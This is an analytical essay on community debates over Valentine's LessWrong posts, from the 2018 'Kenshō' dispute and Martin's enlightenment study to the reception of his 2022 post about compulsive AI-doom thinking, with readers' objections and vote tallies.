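Habryka accepted that Valentine had mended a relationship, but gave little weight to any particular explanation for it, because he thought that people very readily make up stories about why things happened to them. He called this a "lemons problem", a term from the used-car market, where sellers know whether a car is a dud (a lemon) and buyers don't. Buyers therefore won't pay full price for any car, and the owner of a good one can't prove that it is worth more. Likewise, Valentine might have a real skill and still be unable to show it, because people who are fooling themselves say much the same things.

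Valentine was hurt that Habryka found the value of mending a relationship hard to see. He accused Habryka of "Goodharting" on what he would find compelling, meaning that he was pursuing a measure of good evidence instead of good evidence itself. Qiaochu, a mutual friend, agreed that Habryka was treating Valentine too much like a stranger, and thought Habryka had built his argument to be easy to defend rather than to find the truth. Habryka replied that he had considered what he knew of Valentine, and that he found very few people unusually trustworthy about what caused their own improvement. His general distrust of claims to have developed real rationality skills had caused tension between them before.

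Habryka's caution seems justified, but it applies more to why Valentine and his ex made up than to whether they did, which was easier to check. Four months is a short time, and they might have made up anyway. Achmiz pointed out that readers had only Valentine's side of the story, and suggested that testimony from a varied group of credible people would be a start, though not conclusive. Valentine's ex could have said whether he had changed, but nobody in the thread seems to have asked.

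### What Martin's observers saw

For *Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences* (2020), Jeffery Martin questioned adults who said they lived in a lasting state of the kind that religions call enlightenment. His neutral name for this state is "persistent non-symbolic experience", or PNSE. An earlier version of the paper was online by January 2018. A commenter linked to it under *Kenshō*, and another commenter, Richard Kennaway, read it and found it disturbing.

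Martin looked in religious and spiritual communities for people who claimed enlightenment and whose community vouched for them. According to a 2019 review of the earlier version, published on the blog Slate Star Codex, he found about 1,200, but his data came mainly from the first 50. The 2020 abstract gives 319 participants. He interviewed them each for six to twelve hours and sorted their accounts by theme. They described changes in their sense of self, thinking, emotion, perception and memory. These changes tended to come in groups, which he called locations. People at the later locations reported more well-being and less sense of control over their actions.

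Kennaway picked out the places where observers disagreed with the participants. One man's father and sister had died within a week, and he was having serious trouble with one of his children. While he told Martin over dinner that he felt deeply peaceful, another researcher was at the bar asking the man's girlfriend whether he showed any signs of stress. She said he was sleeping badly, he had lost some of his appetite and sex drive, his muscles were tense, and his health was suffering.

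Martin also arranged private yoga sessions for participants who said they had become more aware of their bodies, and concluded from watching them that they were much less aware than they believed. Other participants went to work after their transformation expecting to have to explain themselves, and drove home puzzled that nobody had noticed anything.

Martin's participants were also very sure of themselves. They felt in touch with a deeper reality and tended to insist that their own location was the real thing and that what other people described was not. Kennaway concluded that the state was wireheading and not enlightenment, though he added that he was talking only about them and not about whatever Valentine meant.

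The dinner is close to a test of Ruby's first prediction, and the result counted against it. But it was only one dinner, and a researcher had asked the girlfriend specifically about stress. The man may also have been right about how he felt, since a grieving person can lose sleep and still feel at peace. Martin's selection method favoured people who were confident about their enlightenment, and interviews can't show what they were like before. A change could also be real even if colleagues notice nothing on the first day. Martin isn't a detached observer. He lists his affiliation as the Center for the Study of Non-Symbolic Consciousness, and Kennaway found that he had written a book promoting these states. His involvement makes the unflattering cases somewhat more believable, since he had no obvious reason to invent them.

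The study shows that people can be sincere, certain and wrong about exactly the kinds of benefit Valentine had listed, which is a good reason to want an outside witness. It doesn't show that Valentine was mistaken about himself. When a reader asked him to place himself on Martin's scale, he said the paper looked longer than he wanted to dig through just then.

### After the argument

Valentine went back to fake frameworks in February 2018 with *The Intelligent Social Web*, which has since received 256 points from readers' votes, and *Mythic Mode*, which has received 71. The first post described social pressures that readers could recognise from their own lives, and they could use it without having had a kenshō. *Mythic Mode* asked them to try something that might affect their judgement.

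Valentine had put "Fake Framework" at the top of *The Intelligent Social Web* partly to avoid another argument with Habryka about lemons. When LessWrong later reviewed its 2018 posts, someone helping to run the review proposed making the label a convention. Authors would mark a post as a fake framework in a line at the top and wouldn't have to defend the practice each time. In return, if the framework remained in use, people would expect somebody to eventually connect it to the rest of science, or at least explain its limits. This could take years, but a first step would be to list the relevant psychology and the experiments worth running. The reviewer suspected that the 2018 quarrels had been more about whether anyone would ever do this work than about labels.

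Valentine accepted the label and thought the larger aim was noble, but left the work to others. He rewrote the post, cutting the introduction and explaining more plainly how to Look at one's social role. He admitted that in 2018 he had been "loving the frustration of being misunderstood", and had got exasperated when he could have been clearer.

These posts belonged to a series, which Valentine gave up, about what he called "ontology cracking". The series would have explained how he thought mythic mode had worked on him and how other people might use it. Another planned post started from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a being called Omega that predicts your choices. Omega puts a fortune in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second, smaller prize alone. If Omega bases its prediction on your picture of yourself and not on what really drives your choices, you do best by sincerely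 believing you will leave the smaller prize and then taking it anyway. Valentine thought other people play Omega's part in ordinary life, which gives everyone a reason to be wrong about themselves. This is much closer to what Kosoy had asked for than anything he told her in the thread.

The quarrel resumed in July 2023, after Claybrough reread the thread and judged that Achmiz had mostly not been given the concrete benefits he asked for. Valentine asked Achmiz what he would offer as cake if somebody doubted that people fall in love. Achmiz said he would first show that it happens by pointing out how well descriptions from many cultures and periods agree, some by people in love and some by those watching them. To show its value, he would mention friends who were visibly happier with their partners.

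Valentine thought he had said similar things about kenshō. The people he knew who had been through it were more alive and had less patience for pretence, though many had also gone through break-ups, illness or financial collapse on the way, and he admitted he might be hearing mainly from the survivors. Achmiz said his own answer had only been a sketch, and asked again for the specifics he had requested in 2018. He also asked Valentine to describe a paranoid delusion in the same way. Valentine couldn't see the relevance and suspected him of verbal sparring. But the question was good, because delusions are real experiences too, and showing that an experience happens doesn't show that you should trust it or want it.

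Valentine had said that he could sometimes tell people to look here, then here, and something would click. When a different reader asked for an example, Valentine described listening for people "adding extra" in his coaching sessions. You can say "This is a cup" and mean only that it is a cup, or you can say it in a tone that adds that you keep a cup beside you because you look after yourself, which makes you good. When he hears the second tone, he usually finds some pain behind it that the person hasn't recognised, and he helps them notice it. "This is cake!" the reader replied, adding that he had tasted this cake before. He already knew that people do this, and would have looked for the belief behind the feeling. The example was specific enough to satisfy him, but it wasn't yet what Achmiz had asked for, which was a result that would impress someone without the skill, as a good drawing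 impresses someone who can't draw.

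## Did the earlier dispute shape how readers took "Here's the exit"?

Valentine published "Here's the exit" on 21 November 2022, nearly five years after *Kenshō*. That April, Yudkowsky had written that humanity would probably not survive AI, and Valentine noticed more talk of AI on LessWrong and "a stronger tone of doom". He thought this would be too much for some readers because it had once been too much for him. When he was teaching at CFAR in 2015 and 2016, even how CFAR handled rubbish at its workshops had seemed to affect whether humanity survived. The feeling was often thrilling, but sometimes he collapsed into despair, and before he stopped he had what he calls a brush with severe depression and suicide.

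### The argument of the post

Valentine calls the pattern a game but explains it as an addiction. Someone has a pain they can't bear to feel. Thinking about the end of the world gives them something outside themselves to fear and puts their body into fight-or-flight. The thinking distracts them from the pain without removing it, so they have to keep thinking. To them, this feels like facing the truth, and checking the arguments again only gives them more to think about.

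Valentine says more than once that AI risk is real, and that the usual arguments for it "might very well be perfectly correct". He is talking about what thinking about that risk does for the person, and someone can use a true belief as a distraction.

His remedy is to "land on Earth and get sober". When thoughts about AI come up, he suggests pausing, feeling what is going on in your body, breathing for a few seconds, and then carrying on. He advises doing this gently and a little at a time, and expecting something like withdrawal, because the feeling gets stronger when you stop distracting yourself from it. He also recommends the free videos of Irene Lyon, who teaches a similar approach as a way of processing trauma. One reader thought this was rather little for a post with that title, and compared it to texting an alcoholic friend a link to the Alcoholics Anonymous homepage.

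Valentine also thinks people can't do much about AI until they are sober, because frightened people alarm one another and make the situation worse. His example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed that month. Near the end, he tells readers that AI looks so threatening because they are clever and are projecting their "inner hell onto the external world". This is hard to reconcile with his assurance that the arguments may be correct, so readers who thought he was dismissing the danger had some reason to.

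### Panic and the locked room

The post gives one rule that anyone can apply to themselves. If your body has gone into emergency mode over something, but your survival doesn't depend on what you do within minutes, "you are not perceiving reality accurately". A raised pulse while you sit reading about AI would be a sign of this.

A commenter offered a counterexample. You are locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit combination lock, and each attempt takes a second, so trying all 100,000 combinations would take almost 28 hours. Nothing you do in the next minute will decide whether you live, but you are right to think you are in mortal danger. Another reader replied that the rule concerns the pounding heart that prepares you for an attacker with a spear, which doesn't help you open a lock, and that you need steady resolve in that room instead.

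The reply is right about what would help. Three days leaves you about 44 hours to spare even with the worst luck, which is enough time to sleep, and you are less likely to skip a combination if you are calm. But the reply also changes the rule. A prisoner who panics sees the danger accurately but reacts unhelpfully, so Valentine shouldn't say the prisoner is "hallucinating", as he says of people stressed about AI.

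A pulse can also rise for other reasons, such as an exam or a good film. One commenter pointed out that a faster heartbeat at the thought of AI isn't decisive either way, and suggested listing a dozen such signs and asking people which ones applied to them. Another proposed giving two groups the same research problem, one in "doom mode" and one sober, and comparing their progress. An experimenter could hardly order people to panic, but could teach Valentine's practice to half of a group of anxious researchers and compare them with the rest.

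### Back to the phone world?

Readers who remembered *Kenshō* had good reason to find "Here's the exit" familiar, because in both posts Valentine explains disagreement in advance as a symptom of whatever is wrong with the person disagreeing. In the 2018 post's analogy, anyone who answered him with the map and the territory was still looking at their phone. In 2022, his response to anyone who answered him with facts about AI was "None of this is relevant", and he said that the need to know what to do about the real AI problem was "coming from the addiction to the game".

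Valentine also said both times that he had no wish to persuade people. He told readers of the new post that they were welcome to object to his framing, but added "Frankly I don't care", and he offered help to those who could "feel the thread of truth" in it. His remedy is also related to Looking. He asks people to keep coming back to "feeling your body without story", which is close to the perception prior to thought that he describes in the earlier thread.

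Valentine also seems to have expected the same trouble. In 2018, replying to a comment on Sotala's explanation, he predicted that applying Looking to LessWrong's favourite ontology would set off "a kind of allergic reaction". In 2022 he played down his idea that thoughts of doom spread and evolve like living things, because on LessWrong it "triggers an unhelpful allergic response".

But the new post also supplied much of what critics had asked for in 2018. Valentine said it was for people whose fear was hurting them and who wanted it to stop. He described a practice that takes a few seconds and needs no earlier insight. The benefit was less fear, which someone with no special skill could recognise, so it would have counted as cake.

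### The daughter's arm

Valentine writes that the illusion "does the 'daughter's arm' thing" by drawing people's attention to facts and arguments. The phrase refers to anosognosia, a condition in which some stroke patients who can't move an arm deny that it is paralysed. When asked why the arm isn't moving, they make up reasons, and a few say that it belongs to someone else, such as a daughter. LessWrong members had discussed the condition before.

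The image reasonably suggests that a person can keep producing arguments for a belief when something other than argument is keeping it in place. But a doctor doesn't have to rely on being certain, because everyone else in the room can see that the patient's arm doesn't move. In the same discussion, another member noted that he could see his left arm move and was typing with it, whereas patients make excuses for not being able to do such things. Valentine has no evidence this good to show a reader who is afraid of AI. He can point to the reader's pulse, which shows that the reader is alarmed but not why.

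Valentine used the image again in the *Kenshō* thread, around late 2023. He said he was tired of arguing with "logic machines", and that he was no less certain for being unable to prove to them that it wasn't their daughter's arm. A critic found the metaphor ironic, since Valentine was the one whose certainty no demonstration could shake, and many people thought he was out of touch with reality. The critic added that the metaphor didn't really fit either side, because Valentine's claims were too vague to be obviously wrong. Valentine answered, "What do you think the patient must think about the doctor's certainty?"

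He had a point, but it applies to him as well. The doctor and the patient can be equally certain, so neither one's certainty settles the matter. By this time, Valentine plainly saw the two disputes as one. But the exchange took place about a year after "Here's the exit" appeared, so it can't have influenced the post's first readers.

### The critic who had read the rest

One long comment does bring up Valentine's record. The commenter called the post "emblematic" of a problem with most of his writing, which is that readers have to put up with a great deal of projection and manipulation to get the useful insights. The commenter remembered Valentine saying elsewhere, roughly, that he had tried for years to put things the way rationalists wanted and had given up. The commenter took this to show that Valentine saw phrases like "for me" as an empty ritual because he couldn't see the distinction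 they mark.

The critic then quoted passages from the post. Valentine opens by saying that naming the game is rude and that he will do it anyway, which makes him look brave. He says you have to be living in an illusion to be terrified of the end of the world, which assumes that everyone else is making the mistake he used to make. He wonders whether a sentence was too opaque for the reader "just yet", and the critic thought "yet" implied that the reader would come to agree if they kept listening.

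Valentine replied that he had been thinking about the comment since it appeared and believed he saw its point. He strongly disagreed with its account of what he had been trying to do, which he said made it hard to agree with any of it in public.

This is the best evidence that his reputation mattered, but it is weaker than it looks. The critic complained about a habit in his writing and didn't mention Looking. The critic also thought the core message was good and that many people on LessWrong needed it. Knowing the earlier posts probably made the pattern easier to spot, but a newcomer could have objected to the same sentences for the same reasons.

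### Other readers' objections

Several people made complaints like those from 2018 without mentioning anything else Valentine had written. One called the post "a rather fully general counterargument", written in a "woo" style. By the same reasoning, this commenter said, you could tell Red Sox fans that they were addicted to suffering and that their bodies wanted them to stop, then blame any disagreement on the addiction. Another reader compared Valentine to someone who tries to free a cult member by telling him that his anger proves them right.

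These commenters may have remembered *Kenshō*, but Valentine had again written a post that explained away objections, and people would object to that whether or not they knew he had done it before. One of his defenders came close to retelling the phone parable. This reader wrote that some people know both the game and what lies outside it and nod along "because to them it's obvious", while the others know only one of the two and argue about quirks.

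Other objections had no particular connection with the 2018 dispute. The commenter gjm thought it very plausible that some people's terror of AI comes from a pain that has nothing to do with AI. gjm would have considered the post very valuable if Valentine had written that this happens to some people and explained how to find out whether you were one of them, but objected that he had written as though it was true of everyone.

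Richard Ngo, another member, agreed that decisions driven by deep fear often turn out badly, and said that paying attention to his body had helped him get over his annoyance at the post. But he objected that it seemed to offer a choice between getting sober and staying drunk. He expected that almost all good and important work had come from people who had only partly sorted themselves out. He also thought the belief that you must heal before you can be useful could spread and do harm, much like the belief that you must control everything for AI to go well. Another reader had seen this happen to several friends, who could be paralysed as easily by "I'm traumatized and need to fix it" as by the fate of the universe.

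Valentine answered that he meant the particular trauma that drives the game, and wasn't telling people to heal all their traumas before working on AI. But he saw "basically no point" in someone working on AI risk unless they dissolved that trauma, or could at least watch it start up and stop it from taking over. This narrowed the claim but left it just as absolute, and Ngo edited his comment to say he objected to that version too.

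Some readers didn't have the experience Valentine described. One wrote that his inner life wasn't like this, "Not even a little", and that he still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. Another had felt such terror from the age of five until about ten, after realising that they and everyone they loved would die and that the universe would end. They had worked this out alone, without a forum, and it had felt neither epic nor fun. So people can be terrified about the end of the world without playing the game, though their terror may still involve a pain they can't bear to feel.

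Perhaps the most telling complaint came from a reader who already did most of what Valentine recommends. They limited their involvement with AI risk, worked partly on other things to stay grounded, and were interested in trauma and bodily awareness. When they skimmed the post, they felt awful and helpless, and they stopped reading by using the skill it teaches. They thought it told people to distrust themselves and follow new, rigid instructions. This reader liked the practice but disliked how Valentine presented it, so distaste for talk about the body can't explain their reaction.

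### The people it described

The post also reached some of the readers it was meant for. One, who felt they had escaped by luck, wished they had had it in 2018, when they were "spiraling really badly". Another said it would once have been very good advice for them, both for their own well-being and for doing any good in the world. They added that they still took AI risk seriously.

A third reader had often brooded over AI strategy to escape other things, and had needed to stop before making any progress on the problem. But this reader would have found the post frightening at the time, because they relied heavily on being the sort of person who worried about AI to feel socially secure. Becoming more secure in other ways had helped, as had some strict rules. Looking inward and fighting the habit directly had rarely worked. So even someone who recognised the addiction might have needed a different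 cure from the one in the post.

Anna Salamon had described similar trouble before Valentine's post. In a passage one commenter quoted, she estimated that she had talked to "small hundreds" of people who were coming to take AI scenarios seriously, and guessed that this was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some no longer knew whether they were allowed to buy a hot cocoa when the money could go to something important. Her account suggests that the distress is fairly common, but not that it usually starts with an older pain. The people she describes seem to have drawn an impossible conclusion from a belief about the future.

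Many readers accepted part of the post and disliked the rest. The critic who called it emblematic thought the rule about minutes was worth considering. A friendlier reader, reviewing the post later, singled out the same rule as what they wished they had read a year earlier. The rule was the part people could use without first accepting Valentine's account of what was wrong with them.

### How much did his reputation matter?

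If the quarrel over Looking had turned LessWrong readers against Valentine, they should have received his other posts badly too. His profile on the site gives rough evidence. Three months after *Kenshō* he published "Noticing the Taste of Lotus", about noticing when something such as a game has captured your motivation. "We're already in AI takeoff", from March 2022, argued that runaway ideas already exploit people much as a runaway AI might. "Slack matters more than any outcome" came out less than six weeks after "Here's the exit" and again discussed addiction, this time as part of a general account of how people make problems worse by fixating on one result.

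The most popular, "The hostile telepaths problem" (2024), starts with people who can partly read your mind and may punish you for what they find, such as a parent who makes a child say sorry and mean it. One way to cope is to deceive yourself, so there is nothing for them to find. A reader of "Here's the exit" later suggested combining the two posts. In this reader's view, people who fixate on AI doom to hide something from themselves may have a good reason for hiding it, and they should respect their reluctance to look while gently guessing at the cause.

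| Post | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kenshō* | January 2018 | 74 | 299 |
| "Noticing the Taste of Lotus" | April 2018 | 220 | 81 |
| "We're already in AI takeoff" | March 2022 | 146 | 119 |
| "Here's the exit" | November 2022 | 119 | 180 |
| "Slack matters more than any outcome" | December 2022 | 164 | 56 |
| "The hostile telepaths problem" | October 2024 | 383 | 89 |

The scores don't measure agreement very well. LessWrong had only recently moved to new software when *Kenshō* appeared, its readership has changed since, and people go on voting for years. A high comment count doesn't necessarily indicate disagreement either, since a long thread may be friendly or consist largely of the author's own replies. Still, the two posts in the table that explain away disagreement most openly have the lowest scores and the most comments. Readers were willing to upvote Valentine's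 posts soon after each dispute, which is evidence against a lasting grudge.

Valentine's reputation may also have helped him. The commenter with the Red Sox example thought people treated the post charitably only because of their social connections to him. Another commenter would normally have assumed that a post written like this had little value, but hesitated because other readers seemed to disagree. An unknown author might have had fewer critics who were tired of his style, but also fewer readers willing to look for the good parts.

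Someone could get the point of "Here's the exit" while still puzzled by Looking, the idea that caused the first dispute, though the evidence for this is only one reader's comment. In June 2024, a commenter called mesaoptimizer reported understanding "Here's the exit" and "We're already in AI takeoff" well enough to model what Valentine meant, but still not understanding *Kenshō*. The later posts seemed to be about noticing what makes you lose sight of the bigger picture, and mesaoptimizer doubted that you had to stay at the level of perception before thought to get the benefits Valentine had claimed for Looking.

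The earlier dispute may have influenced the reception more through its effect on Valentine than through its effect on his readers. In 2018 he tried to answer people in a long thread and came away exasperated. In 2022 he predicted that people would dissect any attempt to name the game, refused in advance to debate it, and left out the qualifications that gjm would have liked. He may have written this way because he was addressing frightened people, who don't need another argument about AI. But if he had also given up on convincing LessWrong, the dispute helped produce the wording that new readers disliked, including those who had never heard of Looking.
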